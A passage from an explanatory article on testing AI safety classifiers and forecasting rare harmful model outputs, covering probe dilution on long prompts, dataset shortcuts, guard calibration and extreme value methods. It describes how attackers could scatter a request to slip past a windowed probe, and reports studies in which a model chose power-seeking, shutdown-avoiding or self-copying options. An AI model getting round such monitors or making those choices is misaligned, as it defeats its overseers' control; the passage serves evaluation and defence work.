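But extra text can raise the maximum score. Suppose one token in a million in harmless code scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The 20-head probe flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of long ones. The linear probe that took the highest value of a moving average had a milder form of this problem on code, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

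The rolling-means probe is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. A single stray token has less effect because the nine ordinary tokens in its window usually lower the average, whereas a harmful request of 50 tokens fills several windows completely. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

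Training on long prompts worked about as well. The ordinary attention probe then missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so its design could handle long prompts once it was trained on them. But this training took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations for a large set of million-token prompts do not fit in the processors' memory.

The rolling-means probe fixed the problem with length but not the others. It missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 43% for the attention probe it improved on. Both missed about 2.4% of published jailbreaks, while the linear probe missed 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more of the jailbreaks than either (8.7%) but far fewer of the stories (21%). A developer who tested only on jailbreaks would therefore have picked a worse classifier for stories.

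### A small error with a blind spot inside it

The linear probe's weighted test error was 6.18%, which gives no hint that it missed almost every long attack. The calculation behind the figure is

(50F + 2H + 5M) / 57,

where F is the average false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts, H is the average on harmless questions about security, and M is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks. For the linear probe these are 0.775%, 9.805% and 58.84%. (The formula printed in the paper applies the weights to each dataset separately, which would give 12.3%, but the published errors match the version with group averages.)

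The five sets of attacks split a weight of 5, so each has 1/57 of the total weight. Missing every long attack would add 1.75 percentage points to the error, and the linear probe, which misses 99.13% of them, adds 1.74. Long harmless prompts are one of two sets that split a weight of 50, so a percentage point of false alarms on them adds 25 times as much to the error as a percentage point of misses on long attacks.

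These weights explain why the linear probe with the plain average ranks above the one with the moving average, which caught 98% of long attacks. An operator may well prefer the plain average, since almost all traffic is harmless and flagging 13.55% of long coding prompts would make the service hard to use. The weighted error fits that preference, but it is not evidence that the chosen probe works on each kind of attack.

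An earlier version of the metric gave misses one fifth as much weight. With thresholds chosen under that version, the linear probe missed every long attack, yet its weighted error was 1.63%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, missed 55% of the long attacks but had a higher weighted error of 1.78%.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade can combine a probe's low cost with a language model's broader knowledge. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. Prompts scoring below the lower threshold passed, those above the upper threshold counted as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. The best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Another setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the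 cost.

The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers made the comparison by trying different thresholds on the test data, which somewhat favours the cascade. They also report the cascade's weighted error but don't break it down by kind of attack.

A cascade can correct the probe only where its score is uncertain. In the dilution example, every long prompt scores close to −1, whether or not it contains an attack, so the probe would pass the attacks with high confidence and the cascade would not send them to Flash. The average therefore had to be replaced before a cascade could help.

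### Leaving out a whole dataset

Differences that are harder to notice than a million-token prompt, such as the style in which one research group writes its test prompts, can also make a classifier look better than it is. Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. They included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary messages. He then trained linear probes on the activations of four open language models.

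The usual test is *cross-validation* with random splits. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Nearly every test prompt then comes from a dataset that also has thousands of prompts in the training data. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 each contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so features that identified one of these datasets also predicted the correct label. A probe could do well on the Enron dataset, a collection of harmless company e-mails, by learning what those e-mails look like.

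In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, the researcher trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. When one harmful input is paired with one harmless input, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the area fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

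Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy for each.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the rest of the dataset in training | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but sampling is unlikely to explain the large ones. On the Enron messages, which are all harmless, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. This is the same kind of drift that moved the jailbreak detectors' thresholds. A developer also can't predict one model's result from another's. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks placed in the output of software tools, while the probe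 on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

Part of the drop in the area under the curve may come from the way Fomin pooled the scores. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the 17 probes may not share a scale. Pooling can therefore put prompts from different datasets in the wrong order even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. Recalibration might correct these differences in scale, but not poor ranking within a dataset.

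### Shortcuts that identify the dataset

Fomin looked for the clues the probes used by applying a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, most of them zero for any one input. Using these features, a simple classifier correctly identified the source dataset for 96.6% of prompts.

Fomin then checked whether the features most important to the probe stayed important without particular datasets. If feature j has weight w in the full probe and weight w₋ᵢ when dataset i is left out, its *retention* is the smallest value of

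w₋ᵢ / w

over all the datasets. A feature whose retention is near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 had a retention of no more than one half, and Fomin counted these as shortcuts. The share was 28% on this model and 44% on the larger Gemma-3-27B. It depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging on Llama-3.1-8B from 14% at a retention of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

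The evidence does not support blaming the gap on the shortcuts, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it. Switching off all 14 changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Another possible cause is that a left-out dataset contains attacks unlike any in the others, in which case even a probe that used no shortcuts would do worse. Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures the combined effect of shortcuts and unfamiliar attacks.

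Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. They included giving some examples more weight, balancing the classes, and removing the activation directions that best identified the dataset. Removing those directions raised accuracy on one left-out dataset by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, and average accuracy fell slightly. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one may also remove some of the other.

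Results also depend on which attacks a benchmark contains. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but 27.4% of instructions hidden in material such as documents and e-mails. Fomin's probe was tested on datasets left out of its training, with its threshold set to give a similar false positive rate of 3% to 4%. It caught 64.7% of the plainly harmful requests and 53.1% of the hidden instructions. Either classifier could have the higher overall detection rate, depending on the benchmark's mix of the two attack types.

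### Prompting the model before reading the probe

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve the probe's transfer by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify that message. They applied the probe to the activations at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that the model's answer stayed the same. To avoid the pooling problem, they compared the harmful prompts from every left-out dataset with one shared set of harmless prompts.

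Asking the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" raised the average area by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An unrelated sentence of similar length made no difference on Llama or Qwen but helped a little on Gemma. Asking the model to classify therefore seems to help more than telling it what to look for.

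The gain was largest where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, the area for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 points. But the average could hide declines, as it did in the Gemini study. An instruction just to read the message carefully barely changed Llama's average but lowered the area for Mosscap from 83 to 63 points. David and Fomin stress that their method improves the ranking of prompts but does not recalibrate the scores, so an operator would still have to find a suitable threshold for the new traffic.

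### Predicting a guard model's mistakes

Some operators promise customers that no employee will read their messages, so they cannot label recent traffic by hand. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a second model could judge the safety classifier's decisions instead. They trained or prompted the second model with labelled public data, leaving out each of 13 datasets in turn and testing the model on the one left out.

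Averaged over the datasets, three open guard models missed 46%, 49% and 59% of harmful inputs. Given instructions and ten labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted with 84% accuracy whether the weakest guard was right, compared with 58% for always trusting that guard. For the other two guards, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 79% and 83%, compared with about 68% and 69% for always trusting them.

When a guard has only two possible answers, predicting that it is wrong is the same as choosing the other answer, so the error predictor is a second classifier that has seen the first one's answer. GPT-5.4 may have done well largely because it is a better classifier than the small guards. It will not detect errors caused by blind spots it shares with them.

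Other versions of the predictor gave probabilities, but these were unreliable. Even for the best pairing, confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions. The 36% of a guard's decisions that one predictor rated most likely to be correct had an error rate of 10%, compared with about a third for all the guard's decisions. However, the researchers used the labels of the left-out datasets to find this cut-off, and an operator who cannot read the traffic would not have such labels. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for deciding which cases need a stronger check, but advise against using it to estimate a guard's overall accuracy.

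### Confidence on new benchmarks and agent traces

An operator may use a guard model's confidence to decide whether to block an input, pass it or send it to a reviewer. This works only if the confidence reflects how often the guard is right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and an average of this kind hid the confident misses in Biswas's tests. To calculate it, the tester groups decisions by confidence, compares each group's confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a guard makes 1,000 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 600 right, its error is 35 percentage points.

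Calibration errors are moderate on benchmarks of ordinary prompts and answers. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared guards on benchmarks that they had kept out of their own model's training. Their guard's calibration error averaged 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for Alibaba's widely used Qwen3Guard. Other developers do not always publish their training data, so these benchmarks may not have been new to every guard.

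Unlike most guards, theirs hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is harmful and once on the assumption that it is harmless. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. When the researchers moved a harmful phrase around within harmless filler, their guard performed about equally well wherever the phrase was, while several conventional guards did much worse when it came early in a long text. Their guard's consistency may be due to its scoring method, since filler that is equally likely on both assumptions adds nothing to the score.

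Some guards also raised false alarms on harmless prompts that sound violent, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. One version of IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 72% of these prompts, Lek and colleagues' own guard flagged 12%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%.

Calibration is much worse when the form of the input changes. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on agent traces (logs of an AI agent's steps and tool use) and on inputs to be judged against an accompanying policy. Every public guard they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of these unfamiliar formats. A guard built for agent traces was weaker on the policy inputs, and one built for policy inputs failed on the traces.

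To fix this, they took 1,000 cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, an agent trace and a log of several agents working together. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model to treat the forms alike and to be less confident when its answers to them disagreed. Across three benchmarks, the model's F1 score rose by an average of 45 points and its calibration error fell by 35. Performance on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed.

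The agent-trace benchmark is a weaker test of unfamiliar input, because the training data already contained synthetic traces and the benchmark differed mainly in its source and log format. The two policy benchmarks were further from the training data, and F1 rose by 61 points on one and 18 on the other. The benefit of training on several forms therefore varies widely, even among formats that were new to the guard.

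### Inputs that nobody has collected

A left-out dataset represents a source that has not appeared yet. For that purpose, the number of datasets matters more than the number of prompts, just as 100 paraphrases of one request can amount to a single test. Fomin's 105,000 prompts provide 17 tests of how a probe performs on a new source.

If a classifier performed acceptably on all 17, and future sources were independent draws from the same population, the 95% upper limit on the share of sources where it fails would be

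1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16%.

A developer could therefore not rule out failure on one new source in seven, however many prompts each dataset contained. By the symmetry argument behind conformal prediction, if the next source is exchangeable with the 17, it has about a one in 18 chance of being harder than all of them. This argument doesn't limit how much harder it could be. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's lowest detection rate on any wholly harmful dataset was 43%, but its rate on the next dataset could be zero, as the rate on InjecAgent was with the smaller Qwen model.

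Both calculations tend to overstate how well the classifier performs. Researchers often copy each other's methods, so new datasets resemble old ones more than new attacks do, and Fomin warns that shared methods make the measured gap too small. If the datasets are unlike real traffic, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Attackers also look for a source on which the classifier fails, and none of these experiments estimates how likely they are to find one.

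Developers can prepare better for differences they can name in advance. Because Gemini accepts a million tokens, they could foresee million-token attacks and build examples before any user sent one. The same goes for other languages, longer conversations and new log formats. Even then, the examples cover only part of each category. Kramár and colleagues inserted each harmful request in one piece, which suits a probe that processes ten tokens at a time. An attacker could scatter the request through many files so that no ten-token window looks harmful, and the published results don't include a miss rate for such attacks.

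Held-out data also becomes less useful as a test when researchers use it to choose a design. Kramár and colleagues had an automated system, AlphaEvolve, propose about 2,500 probe designs, and the score that guided its search included errors on long prompts. The final design missed only 4.76% of long attacks after training on short prompts alone. But because performance on long prompts had helped select the probe's architecture, a fair test on unfamiliar input would need something other than long prompts.

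## Forecasting the worst cases from the largest observed risks

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A chatbot may refuse two harmful requests when tested, even if it would comply with one once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. If testers can measure these probabilities, the highest ones among a few thousand requests may indicate how high they will get among several million. Hydrologists similarly use a branch of statistics called extreme value theory to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

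### Three forms for the largest value

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal curve, for almost any distribution the draws come from. A similar theorem covers the largest of many independent draws. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the sample grows, that distribution has one of three forms:

- The *Gumbel* form arises when large values become rare roughly exponentially. In the simplest case, each tenfold increase in the sample raises the typical maximum by the same amount.
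- The *Fréchet* form arises when large values become rare more slowly, following a power law. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the typical maximum by the same factor.
- The *Weibull* form arises when values have an upper limit that they approach in a regular way. Each tenfold increase shrinks the remaining gap to the limit by the same factor.

One formula covers all three. If z is the rescaled maximum of a large sample, the probability that it is at most z is

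exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)),

where ξ is positive for the Fréchet form and negative for the Weibull form. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)), which is the Gumbel form.

A related theorem describes all the values above a high level, not only the maximum. In the Gumbel case, the logarithm of the share of values above a level falls in a nearly straight line as the level rises. The line is exactly straight for an exponential distribution. For a normal distribution it bends slowly, so short extrapolations are safer than long ones.

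Analysts fit a curve to only the largest observations. An engineer who wants to predict the height of a once-in-fifty-years wave learns almost nothing from calm days. A curve fitted to every wave would mostly match the ordinary ones, and a mismatch too small to notice in the middle of the curve can become a huge error in the tail. However, there are few large observations, so the result depends heavily on chance.

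### Elicitation probability

To apply this to a language model, a tester needs a continuous measure of each query's risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled answer to a query shows the unwanted behaviour. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same query can get many refusals and then a harmful answer.

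Such low but non-zero probabilities are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word, according to an automated judge. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For the other four models, this share ranged from 18% to 99.5%.

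A tester can estimate an elicitation probability by asking the same question many times. If the unwanted behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which takes less computation. Directed sampling can estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by repeating the question.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the *Gumbel-tail method*. It has five steps, all using natural logarithms.

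1. Draw m evaluation queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher score means a higher risk.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the survival S(ψ), which is the share of all possible queries that would score higher. The estimate for the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1).
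4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to those ten points. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Find the score that one query in n exceeds by setting S to 1/n. The result is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

(The paper prints the formula for Q(n) with the sign of b reversed, but the version here follows from the line before it.)

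The double logarithm maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so the straight line never gives a probability above 1, however far it is extended. Jones and colleagues argue for a straight line by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing used. The two are comparable because searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but extreme value theory would also allow the other two forms.

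As a simplified example with two points, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the straight line it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability of at least |
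|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% |

In the formula, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. The worst of 1,000 evaluation queries fails once in 10,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly have passed an ordinary test. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts.

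The forecast in this example depends heavily on the second point. If the one-in-1,000 probability were 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%. If it were 10^−3, the forecast would rise to 18%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, and Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts depend on which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

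The same line gives forecasts of three quantities:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some level. In the example, about one query in 2.4 billion exceeds 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of one in 10,000, the aggregate risk is 63%.

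### Tests on requests for dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would not refuse wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out one fact without mentioning it. They divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the deployment set's actual worst query. They ran the queries on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, and on the two base models from which Anthropic made them, so the results come from models several generations old.

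For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, which is equivalent to a log-normal model of −log p. This method extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. Its last two rows come from the experiment on misaligned choices described below.

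| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better in every row, but its errors were still large. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell whether it is within a factor of ten, because the method gives no margin of error.

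Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Each question has 100,000 queries, which allows only one test per model at 90,000. The paper describes accuracy as declining with deployment size, but in its detailed results the Gumbel-tail error is lower at 90,000 queries than at 10,000 for three of the four evaluation sizes. With so few tests at the larger deployment sizes, the results are weak evidence about how the error grows with the gap between evaluation size and deployment size.

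Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, so the direction of the errors matters too. The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. But even a perfect value of Q(n), the level that one query in n exceeds, would be lower than the actual maximum 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it. Compared with that 63%, the Gumbel-tail method leans clearly towards forecasts that are too high.

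For behaviour frequency, the researchers made forecasts only when very few or no evaluation queries exceeded the chosen level. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each question. Averaging the forecasts over those sets halved the Gumbel-tail method's error, so much of the error came from chance differences between sets. A developer normally has only one set and so cannot average forecasts this way. Averaging hardly helped the log-normal method, whose error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 as the evaluation sets grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, because the method fitted the wrong curve and more data only made that fit more precise.

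The tests of aggregate risk covered deployments of up to 500,000 queries. For deployments above 100,000, the researchers drew repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so these deployments could not contain a query worse than the worst of those.

### Sampled answers and reworded questions

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. That probability is only a stand-in for the risk of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, also from 2024. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere.

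The experiments used up to 10,000 queries per question, so the largest deployment was only ten times the size of the largest evaluation set. The most important cases were those in which no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one deployment query did. The forecast exceeded 50% in three quarters of these cases, which left a developer with no warning in the other quarter. The forecast was wrong by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 57 points for a developer who assumed that no deployment query would be worse than the worst evaluation query.

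Angell and colleagues criticise the reliance on hand-crafted stand-ins. They measure each query's probability of a harmful answer directly, then use extreme value theory to forecast the average and worst risk on untested queries, and report accurate predictions. They also found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, can change this probability by several orders of magnitude. An evaluation set with only one wording of each question can therefore miss most of the variation that the forecast depends on.

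### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

The second group of tests involved no attackers. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to turn a general model into, for example, a sales or medical assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of them a misaligned action. Forty-one questions were about seeking power, 33 were about avoiding shutdown, and 33 were about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned option.

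Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error of 0.05 in the worst-query probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. These averages include questions on which some system prompt had already led the model to choose the misaligned option during evaluation, which left little to forecast. On the other questions the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the log-normal method had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.06 against 0.07.

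The Gumbel-tail method had a clearer advantage in forecasting how often a system prompt would lead to a misaligned choice. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method.

The experiment is better evidence about the forecasting method than about power-seeking because of the questions it uses. In one, a government agency asks for help, and the model counts as power-seeking if it would rather create new policies than analyse existing ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

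They also used the forecasts to plan a search for dangerous queries. With a fixed budget, a tester could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in more settings. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was correct 79% of the time.

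### Why the forecast tends to be too high

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains mathematically why the forecasts tend to be too high. The method usually underestimates how rare the top queries are. With 1,000 evaluation queries, it treats the top one as a one-in-1,001 query. The share of queries that score higher does average 1/1,001, but a few evaluation sets with quite ordinary top queries raise that average. The top query is rarer than one in 1,001 in 63% of sets, and rarer than one in 1,443 in half of all sets.

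The top score is therefore usually too high for the position the method gives it. The error is smaller for the second score and almost gone by the tenth, so the line tilts upwards, and extending it magnifies the resulting error.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the average overshoot for a perfectly straight tail. They measure it in units of the tail's slope, which is how much the score rises when queries become e (about 2.7) times rarer. With ten points, the overshoot is 0.79 units for a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation set, 1.53 units for 100 times and 2.26 units for 1,000 times. In the worked example, an overshoot of 1.53 units would give a forecast of 1.7% when the actual maximum is about 0.5%.

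Estimating the rarity of each score differently can remove this average bias, but not the random variation from one evaluation set to another. Using more than ten scores often reduces that variation but includes queries further from the tail. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum increased the number of scores from 10 to 500. The forecast went from too high to too low when the score was the length of the model's answer, and the overshoot grew about sixfold when the score was how improbable the answer's words were on average.

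The second kind of error depends on the shape of the tail. If scores level off as queries become rarer, a straight line runs above them and the forecast is too high. Scores with an upper limit, such as answer length, level off this way. If scores instead rise faster and faster, the line runs below them and the forecast is too low.

### A dangerous category that the evaluation misses

The most serious error occurs when the riskiest queries belong to a rare category that the evaluation set does not contain. For example, an engineer designing a sea wall could fit a model perfectly to a century of storm waves and still learn nothing about the height of a tsunami, because tsunamis come from earthquakes rather than wind.

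If a category has a share ε of all queries, the probability that m evaluation queries all miss it while n deployment queries include it is

(1 − ε)^m × (1 − (1 − ε)^n).

Suppose the category makes up 3 in 100,000 queries, close to the share of harmful Icelandic requests after the shift in the earlier example. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 97% chance of containing none from the category, while a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The probability of both is 92%.

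If the evaluation misses a category of requests, the line describes only the other categories. If the model complies with half the requests in the missed category, the actual worst-query risk is at least 50%, while the forecast in the worked example stays at 1.7%. A good fit doesn't rule out this error, because the ten points may still lie perfectly on the line. Correcting the forecast afterwards doesn't help either, because the evaluation scores would be the same if the category did not exist.

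A larger evaluation set helps only if it is very large. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound, the tester needs about 100,000 queries, as many as in the whole deployment, for a 95% chance of including the category at least once. To draw ten examples on average, enough to fit a line within the category, the tester needs about 333,000 queries. At intermediate sizes the forecast becomes erratic, because one or two extreme scores among the top ten can change the line's slope substantially.

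Jones and colleagues were very unlikely to encounter this problem in their main tests, because one model wrote all the queries for each question from a single set of instructions. This left little room for a distinct, rare category of queries. They state that they did not study differences between evaluation and deployment queries, and that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real traffic. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, with 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked this example to show a large error, but eight of the other 39 sets had larger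 underestimates. Such errors could occur if the evaluation set lacked some kinds of prompt or if the tail rose faster than a straight line.

Their other WildChat measurements mostly showed the opposite error. With one small model, 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including one based on offensive words. So one can't tell from the source of the prompts alone whether a forecast will be too high or too low. A developer cannot treat the method's usual upward bias as a safety margin, because the error from a missed category can be far larger.

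### Training a model to fail predictably

If scores on common queries contain no information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare scores well from the common queries alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that the existing forecast becomes accurate, which they call forecastability training.

Each training step randomly splits a large pool of queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. The procedure fits the line to the evaluation set, measures how far the highest scores in the deployment set lie from it, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared errors. The split changes at every step because when it was fixed, the model learned to raise its scores on the particular queries in the evaluation set.

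Training only for forecast accuracy could make the model less safe. A model that reveals its secrets to everyone is perfectly predictable, and training could also improve accuracy by making common queries riskier until the forecast rose to match the risk of the rare ones. To discourage this, the procedure lets a query influence the model only when the change would lower that query's risk. Another training term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

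In the first experiment, a password game, Schwarzer and Niekum told Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, never to reveal a password, and measured the probability that it would. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and about 0.3% were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. Training used 33 passwords, and the test used seven others.

Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to lower the risk and correcting the forecast without changing the model each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Because the errors are squared, forecastability training made a typical error about eight times smaller on the logarithmic scale. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about the same amount, but forecastability training changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts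 less than a hundredth as much.

Both kinds of training reduced the leak probability of the worst test prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude, which left the risk too low for the gain in forecast accuracy to matter much. The practical benefit in this experiment was the lower risk, with little change to ordinary behaviour.

In the second experiment, a simulated agent crossed an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps, so an evaluation set of 96 layouts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 1,920 usually contained about three. The risk score was the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible reward. Forecastability training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to increase the agent's reward. After a further correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for forecastability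 training and 26 for ordinary training. Forecastability training also reduced the worst gap to less than a third of its original size, a somewhat larger reduction than ordinary training achieved.

The training helped less on a larger language model. In three runs of the password game with an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, it reduced the squared error by an average factor of 1.4. The forecast for that model was more accurate before training, which left less room for improvement, but its error after training was also much larger than the small model's. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the small model's squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

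In both main experiments, the training pool contained the dangerous category. The tests used new passwords and grid layouts, but the same kinds of optimised attacks and dense traps as in training. A developer who wants the same benefit must already have examples of the rare category, and could also use them to measure its risk directly or train the model to resist it. If the pool lacks a category, training won't straighten that part of the tail. The line may then fit all the known queries better, which makes the developer more confident in the forecast even though it is no more accurate for the missing category.

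## Estimating very small failure probabilities by directed sampling

Tail forecasts start from the elicitation probability of each evaluation query, and many of these probabilities are too small to measure by repeating the query. If a failure has probability p, a tester who draws n independent samples expects np failures, and chance moves that count by about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

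1/√(np).

Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the probability is 10^−8, that takes about 10^10 samples for a single query, or 10^12 tokens at 100 tokens per answer. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate that Google processes about 10^15 tokens a month with its Gemini models. At that rate, Google would take about 45 minutes to process the tokens needed for this one measurement.

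*Directed sampling* generates failures more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the probability estimate for this oversampling. The two main methods are importance sampling and multilevel splitting.

### Importance sampling

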